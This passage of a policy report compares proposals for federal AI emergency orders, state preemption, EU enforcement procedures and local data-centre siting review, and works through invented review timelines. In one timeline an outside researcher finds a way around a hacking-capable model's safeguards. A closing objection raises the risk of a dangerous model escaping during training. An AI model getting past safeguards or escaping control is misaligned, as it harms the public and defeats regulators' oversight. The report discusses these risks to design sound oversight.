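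The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let developers sell a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that expires after 45 days and a final one that expires after 90, which the Secretary could renew only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Secretary.

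The June order would probably have failed under these rules. The bill borrows SB 53's idea of catastrophic risk and counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", so Anthropic's finding that other models could do the same work would have been a strong defence. The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to avoid that limit by giving another reason, as the June letter did by citing military intelligence.

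Because orders expire, a suspended model returns unless an official acts. This protects companies from a forgotten suspension, but a cautious Secretary must prove the danger again every three months. Amodei's November outline, which would let the government stop a training run, does not depend on an emergency in the same way.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. A company could pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and up to $2 million a day for not building in a way to shut its model down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). As written, the bill would conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would let only the Commerce Secretary act.

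The harder dispute is over what states would lose. President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025, and in December he signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. The order used a $42.5 billion broadband programme to pressure states, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. It also told officials to draft legislation to preempt those laws, but exempted state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. An executive order can't overturn a state law by itself, so the president still needs Congress, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that this will take a bipartisan deal.

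Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Carson called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In a document released with the draft, Trahan's office said the bill would bring the three states' frontier rules into federal law, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state laws.

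The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrows the ban to three subjects that make up most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315: public reports on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. California could continue to license robotaxis, San Francisco could keep its police from using facial recognition, and a county could refuse a data centre under its ordinary zoning law. It is less clear whether a state could forbid the release of a dangerous model, as New York's legislature once tried to do, because a release ban does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the new bill was better but still needed critical changes, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

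States would give up laws that require reports and audits but can't stop a model, and the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to stop one. That could be a good trade if the Secretary uses the power. If the Secretary never does, the states will have lost information that might have shown the public why a model should be stopped.

The Senate draft offers a similar exchange. It would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe ones, let companies appeal to a federal court, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan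 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the weeks after the election.

Democrats have since put forward their own plans. In October, the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published a framework for catastrophic risks on the same day that a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

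Like Sanders's moratorium bill, these bills will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Democratic majorities could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not an end to differing state laws. Unless they can override a veto, Democrats will need Trump's agreement, and he has asked for fewer state laws.

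## Design features that would make local review useful

Congress may take years to decide who can block an AI model, but a state could improve its own review of data centres much sooner. Most of the features it would need already exist in European product law, New York's energy permits or American medical research. Some work well, others are slow or untested, and all have drawbacks.

### Matching the reviewer to the risk

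County boards have little evidence about AI's wider risks, so a state could leave them to judge noise, wells and traffic while a technical body judges the models. Finland similarly split its nuclear waste decisions between towns and a radiation authority.

The EU's AI Act also divides the work between national authorities, which check AI systems such as software that sorts job applications, and the European Commission, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Governments had until August 2025 to name their authorities and a single contact point, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

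A division of labour leaves a gap if one of the reviewers doesn't exist. An American county that gave up its say over AI's wider risks in 2026 would have left them to federal testers working under unpublished rules. The county could instead, for example, keep the right to send a question to the technical body and get a written answer within 60 days. That would cost little and give residents who fear AI itself a better place than a zoning hearing to raise their concerns.

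### Refusals that follow a project

In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on a test of the private ethics boards that review medical research. Its investigators invented a surgical gel and sent the same fake study of it to three boards. Two rejected the study and the third approved it. The Food and Drug Administration had considered requiring applicants to disclose earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006.

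Data centre developers can apply to one county after another until one approves. A state could make them list every place that has refused the project and attach the findings behind each refusal. The state would also have to override the non-disclosure agreements that, as NCEL (2026) notes, often limit a state's ability to assess data centres.

Disclosure alone may achieve little. With the invented rates used earlier, a developer who can try ten counties gets a harmful project approved 97% of the time. If a disclosed refusal made every later county halve its approval rate from 30% to 15%, the developer would still succeed 84% of the time. Adding a limit of three attempts would cut that to 49%, so the limit matters more than the disclosure in this example.

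Safe projects would lose little. If a refusal lowered their approval rate in later counties from 90% to 80%, 99.6% would still be approved within three attempts. The bigger problem is that an unfair refusal would count against a developer in later applications. Findings should therefore separate faults in the project, such as dirty generators, from faults in the site, such as a school next door. A state's limit would also apply only within its borders, so it would not have stopped xAI from putting turbines in Mississippi.

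### Standards that a project can fail

Ethics boards apply a stronger test than NEPA, which requires only a study. They consider whether researchers have minimised the risks and told participants enough to give informed consent, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A board can approve research, demand changes or refuse it, so accurate warnings are not enough to win approval for dangerous research.

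A state could set numerical standards for data centres, such as a night-time noise limit of 45 decibels at the nearest bedroom and a one-metre limit on how far the water level in neighbours' wells may fall in ten years (both figures are invented). Developers would know what to build, and a board would find it harder to refuse a project just because it was unpopular.

A developer can build to just under each numerical limit, and a list of limits will omit any harm that its writers did not foresee. A general duty to minimise risk covers more, but reviewers can interpret it differently. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* describes separate ethics boards contradicting each other about the same study. A state could set numerical limits for familiar harms and a general duty for the rest, though lawyers would probably dispute what that duty requires.

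### Deadlines and the meaning of silence

New York's siting office for renewable energy (ORES) must decide within a year of receiving a complete application. It has 60 days to check that the file is complete and another 60 to publish a draft permit or a notice that it intends to refuse. The public then has at least 60 days to comment. ORES's *Large Scale Renewable Energy Permitting & Local Governments* (2026) reports that the office issued most permits within eight months of declaring the application complete, and that the average time from submission to permit was 407 days.

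A state audit of 15 projects found a much longer wait. The National Law Review reports that applications took about three years after first filing to be complete, then another eight months to be decided. The two sets of figures roughly agree on the period the deadline covers but differ on the time before it, perhaps because the auditors looked at different projects or started counting sooner. Either way, an office can meet its deadline even when an applicant has waited years for the deadline period to begin. NEPA's time limits similarly leave out the preparation before a study begins.

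A law also has to specify what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. American telecoms rules treat 60 days of silence as consent to certain changes to an existing phone mast. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a national ban on an AI system counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another EU country objects within three months.

Approving a project automatically when the local office misses a deadline gives a slow office a reason to hurry, and it does little damage when officials can reverse the approval. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. For data centres, a safer rule would send the case to another reviewer after a missed deadline, so that the slow office loses its say but its delay doesn't approve the project.

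### Money for the town's own experts

New York makes energy developers pay $1,000 per megawatt into a fund that towns and community groups can spend on studies, expert witnesses and lawyers, so that towns don't have to rely on a developer's own studies. ORES, the state's siting office, has awarded nearly $3.4 million so far.

The money matters because New York holds a trial-like hearing only on serious factual disputes, and a town has to support its claims, such as a resident's worry about a well, with evidence from a qualified expert. A similar bill on large data centres from the Kentucky Legislature (2026) would, as introduced, have the developer pay the actual cost of independent technical review and get back any money the reviewers did not spend.

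At New York's rate, the developer of a 500-megawatt project would pay $500,000 into the fund, which is trivial for a company spending billions but could be a heavy burden for a small solar firm. Towns might also hire whichever expert promises to find a problem. Publishing every report the fund pays for, including those that favour the developer, would make this harder.

### Local objections that force a central decision

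In the EU, one country can act against a dangerous AI system, and the others must then respond. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a system dangerous and in breach of the law gives the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw it. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country, but it must notify the Commission and every other member country, describing the risk and the company's arguments.

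If nobody objects within three months, the ban counts as justified. If somebody does, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide, according to the European Commission's *Article 81*. If the Commission upholds the ban, every country must restrict the system. Otherwise, the first country must lift the ban. For practices that the AI Act prohibits outright, the deadlines are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision.

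This arrangement makes a local refusal useful to people elsewhere and provides a way to correct a bad one. It took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, so it has almost no record. It also doesn't let a country ban a general-purpose model like Fable 5 for breaking the rules on such models; a national authority can only ask the Commission to use its powers.

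Europe's data protection law has a longer record and a different design. A company answers mainly to the regulator where it has its main European base, which for many technology companies is Ireland. Other regulators can object to that regulator's draft decisions, and a joint board settles disputes. The board used this power, for example, when it told Ireland to fine Meta €1.2 billion.

However, the system is slow. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and sent its draft decision to other regulators in February 2025, according to the Data Protection Commission (2025). The EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority fines TikTok €530 million and orders corrective measures* records that the final decision, a €530 million fine, came ten weeks later. Companies also delay the penalties by challenging them in court. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s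 regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) reports that Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2018 and collected less than €20 million, and that companies had challenged 13 of its 15 decisions.

The European Parliament and Council's *Laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) gives the lead regulator 15 months to produce a draft decision, plus one extension of up to 12 months. The rules will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The TikTok draft took 41 months, 14 more than the new maximum. If the lead regulator misses the extended deadline, another regulator that has warned of an urgent need can impose a temporary measure in its own country. A late decision remains valid, so a company can't avoid a fine because the regulator missed its deadline.

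### State boards that can overrule a town

Some American states let a central board overrule local laws that would block a wind or solar farm. New York's board had this power from 2011, but by 2019 it had approved no solar project and five wind developers had withdrawn because of local opposition, according to the New York State Bar Association. In 2020 the legislature replaced the process with a siting office, a single permit and firm deadlines.

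ORES had issued 38 permits by July 2026, for about 4.9 gigawatts. Only one of those projects was operating and eight were under construction, so local opposition was not the only obstacle. According to the statute's text on the New York State Senate website, the office can set aside a local law only if it finds the law "unreasonably burdensome" in view of the state's climate targets and the project's environmental benefits. The office tells towns that it will not grant a waiver merely to save a developer money or trouble.

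Researchers from UMass Amherst and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied 460 wind and solar projects in 19 states where state officials review them. UMass Amherst's *Most US Wind and Solar Projects Win Permits Within About a Year* reports that 90% won approval. Approval rates tended to be higher where boards had to take local preferences into account. Co-author Juniper Katz suggests that developers in those states may adapt their plans before applying. That would be good evidence for local influence without a veto, but those states may also differ in other ways.

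In Ohio, which had weakened its state board's authority, developers cancelled 20% of projects. Inside Climate News' *Ohio Is Where Wind and Solar Projects Go to Die* reports an 80% approval rate for 61 projects in the state.

The obvious drawback is that a town can lose even if nearly all its residents object. *Community Influence in Streamlined Siting Regimes* (Outka and Stokes, 2026) notes that local control is still a dominant model for siting energy projects, although several states have moved some decisions to the state level. Ontario's experience with wind farms suggests that voters may punish a government that takes too many decisions away from local authorities.

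Data centres raise a harder problem, because New York weighs a town's objection against climate targets adopted by its legislature, and no state has an equivalent target for computing power. A board could count tax revenue or a stronger grid as a benefit, but counting "winning the AI race" would give it an excuse to overrule almost any objection. If the board published its reasons, courts and voters could at least see which benefit it relied on. The draft *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (Barrett, 2026) would stop federal agencies from overriding state and local siting decisions on non-federal land, but it would still let a state overrule its own towns.

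### One review that everyone accepts

A medical trial at 20 hospitals once needed approval from 20 ethics boards, which often repeated each other's work. The US National Institutes of Health began requiring a single board for the multi-site studies it funds in 2018, and most other federally funded studies followed in 2020. Under the rule in eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, the funding agency chooses the board or approves the lead institution's choice, so researchers can't simply pick the most lenient one. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* describes exceptions, including cases where tribal law requires further review. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the trials FDA regulates.

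The single IRB rule has saved less work than its designers hoped. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report on a workshop of 63 invited specialists. Most hospitals and universities still made researchers submit studies for an internal review, sometimes almost as thorough as the IRB review they had given up. They had some reason to, since each remains responsible for the people in its own part of the study.

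Green and colleagues warn that central boards could also miss local facts, approving a study that breaks a state's law or accepting a treatment as standard where local doctors don't use it. *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* says there is little data on the mandate's benefits. Pearce (2026) wants patients to have more power over trials and, in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, cites later research that found the mandate had often increased the burden.

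GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing some 2,300 institutional review boards had assessed how well the boards protect people. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. The share of experimental drug research that went to boards outside research institutions rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. By December 2025 officials had held several meetings about how to measure the boards' effectiveness but had not adopted a new method.

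For data centres, a state could commission one study of an aquifer or power grid for every county to use. This would save the counties money and stop a developer from going from county to county until a consultant made a mistake. But an error would affect every county, so the state would need to check the study's forecasts against well measurements and electricity bills. Few agencies have checked their forecasts this way under NEPA.

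### Power to reopen a decision

Frederick County's agreement exposes it to a breach-of-contract claim if it tightens certain rules after approving a data centre. Ethics boards keep more control. According to GAO, they must review ongoing studies at least once a year if the studies carry more than minimal risk. Federal officials dropped annual review for some low-risk studies in 2017 to save work. California's suspension of Cruise's permits after a crash shows how useful the power to withdraw approval can be.

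After a serious incident, the AI Act bars a company from altering the system in a way that could affect the search for a cause until it has told the authorities, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*.

Lenders may charge more for a project that officials can close. They would fear a repeat of Long Island's Shoreham reactor, which was finished but never put into service. A permit could reduce that fear by listing the conditions under which officials can reopen it, such as a well's water level falling faster than forecast. It could also require them to try the cheapest remedy first, such as having a data centre cut its load at night, which is much easier than moving it.

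This power is useless for a model whose developer has published the weights, because people will keep their copies.

### Limits on side payments

The developer of Atlantic Yards paid the office expenses of a group that had signed its community benefits agreement. A state could bar developers from paying the groups they bargain with, much as ethics boards bar members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflict of interest.

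New York's siting office requires developers to sign a benefit agreement with the host community but doesn't cap the amount. Developers have committed more than $300 million to host communities, or about $61,000 per permitted megawatt. The office's slides for local officials advise them to "Be mercenary!" Construction can't start until the office has the signed agreement, so a town can still hold out after the developer has won its permit.

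A published rate per megawatt would remove most of that bargaining. The money could go to the nearest households first, and developers would pay more if they exceeded their noise or water limits. But some towns will put up with a lot for money, while others would refuse any amount. A fixed rate would overpay some and leave others unwilling, so fewer places would volunteer.

### A 500-megawatt data centre

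Suppose a state adopts all ten features and a developer wants to build a 500-megawatt data centre with 40 gas turbines beside it. The numbers in this example are invented, except New York's $1,000 per megawatt for experts.

| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Files one application with the county, water agency and state board, lists earlier refusals and pays $500,000 into the expert fund |
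| 30 | State board | Declares the file complete, or lists everything missing |
| 30–150 | County and water agency | Review the project at the same time, using their own hydrologist and noise engineer |
| 150 | Water agency and county | The agency refuses because wells would fall 3 metres in ten years, and the county refuses because of the turbines and the building's appearance |
| 180 | Developer | Switches most of the cooling to treated wastewater and appeals the other two objections |
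| 220 | Water agency | Approves after its hydrologist forecasts a fall of 0.6 metres, within the one-metre limit |
| 300 | State board | Upholds the refusal of the turbines, overrules the objection to the building's appearance and publishes its reasons |

If the state board had said nothing by day 30, the file would have counted as complete. If the county had said nothing by day 150, the state board would have decided in its place. The water agency and the county each have a veto, but they work at the same time, so neither waits for the other.

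The developer can now build without turbines, which may mean waiting for a grid connection. If it applies in another county in the state instead, the finding about the turbines carries over and the developer has two attempts left. The next county can accept quieter, cleaner equipment without repeating the whole study. But the developer can still take the original plan to another state.

Once the data centre opens, the water agency measures well levels every month, and a fall of more than 0.25 metres in a year reopens the water permit. The developer pays a published rate of $2,000 per megawatt each year, or $1 million in total, to the nearest households first. The county can pass on residents' questions about what the tenant's models could do, but the answers cannot affect the permit.

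Delay costs the developer far more than experts do. If the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of delay rises in proportion to a data centre's size, a 500-megawatt centre loses about $6.8 million a day, so the whole expert fund costs less than two hours of delay. Paying ten times as much for experts would still save the developer money if it shortened the delay by one day.

### A model with strong hacking ability

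Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can break into computer networks better than any available model, and Congress has created a national technical body with the power to block the release. The dates and thresholds in this example are also invented.

The body may refuse a release if an attacker using the model, with its safeguards on, could break into a well-defended test network at least once in 20 attempts, while attackers using existing models succeed less than once in 100. The comparison matters because blocking a model does little good if an attacker can use another one instead.

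| Day | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Submits the model with and without its safeguards, and any results from other governments' tests |
| 0–30 | The body's testers and an outside team that the body chooses | Test the model separately |
| 30 | Both teams | Share their results with the developer and with state officials who have security clearance |
| 40 | A state official | Objects that local hospitals run old software that the model could easily attack |
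| 55 | Head of the body | Allows 200 organisations that defend networks to use the model, delays general release until day 100 and publishes the reasons |
| 100 | Developer | Releases the model to the public after the hospitals have fixed their software |
| 130 | An outside researcher | Reports a way around the safeguards |
| 133 | Head of the body | Suspends the model's hacking functions for up to 45 days |
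| 148 | Developer | Submits better safeguards, which both teams test |
| 155 | Head of the body | Lifts the suspension |

Counties and towns would have no part in this decision, even if the servers were nearby. States could object, and the national body would have to answer them, as the Commission would in Europe. If the head of the body made no decision by day 55, the release would wait another 30 days, and a cabinet secretary would then have to sign a refusal or an approval. This would protect the public without letting an official block a model indefinitely by doing nothing.

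The suspension on day 133 is as quick as the June order against Fable 5, but it leaves the rest of the model running, comes with published reasons and expires. The developer could appeal while the suspension was in force. If the developer planned to publish the weights, the model would have to pass the test without its safeguards, because users could remove them.

The review body would have no authority over a foreign developer that posted a similar model online. A refusal could still keep the strongest models from criminals as long as American developers had the lead.

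### Where the features conflict

Deadlines limit how much testing a reviewer can do. If testers make 60 independent attempts to break into a network and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below one in 20. The same confidence that it is below one in 100 takes about 300 failed attempts, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. More computers can run many attempts at once, but more attempts will not reveal a method no tester has thought of.

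Extra money helps less with a data centre, because a hydrologist may need to measure wells during a dry summer to see how far the water level falls, and a 120-day review that starts in November will miss it. The state could ask for a full year's measurements before the application, but that would bring back New York's long wait before the review period starts.

A single shared review also gives up the redundancy of separate reviews. The model example uses two teams and one decision to try to preserve it. This doubles the cost of testing, and teams that train at the same places may still miss the same things.

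Supporters of local vetoes would object most to the state board. ORES's slides for local officials include advice that the opposition "usually sounds far louder than it actually is", and a board with that attitude might overrule towns too readily. Astra Taylor would lose the chokepoints meant to make the industry negotiate, since a county could refuse turbines but not AI. Supporters also have a good reply to anyone who thinks an override is essential, because Finland's towns had a veto that nobody could override and one of them still accepted the waste.

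A fixed 300-day review could be an improvement in hundreds of places, because a developer who faces a moratorium today may wait six months or a year without getting an answer. People who want faster building would still object to the length of the review and to a new state agency. UMass Amherst's *Fragmented State and Local Authority Complicates Clean Energy Rollout* reports that overlapping state and local rules already slow renewable projects. A neighbouring state with none of these features might also win the developer's project.

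The plan for models would draw objections from opposite directions. David Sacks's complaint about fixed costs would apply to any small company whose model came close to the threshold. The people most afraid of advanced AI would object that testing finished models is too late, because a dangerous model can escape or be stolen during training. Covering training as well, as Amodei proposes, would answer the second objection, but it would give the national body even more power and make its mistakes more harmful.
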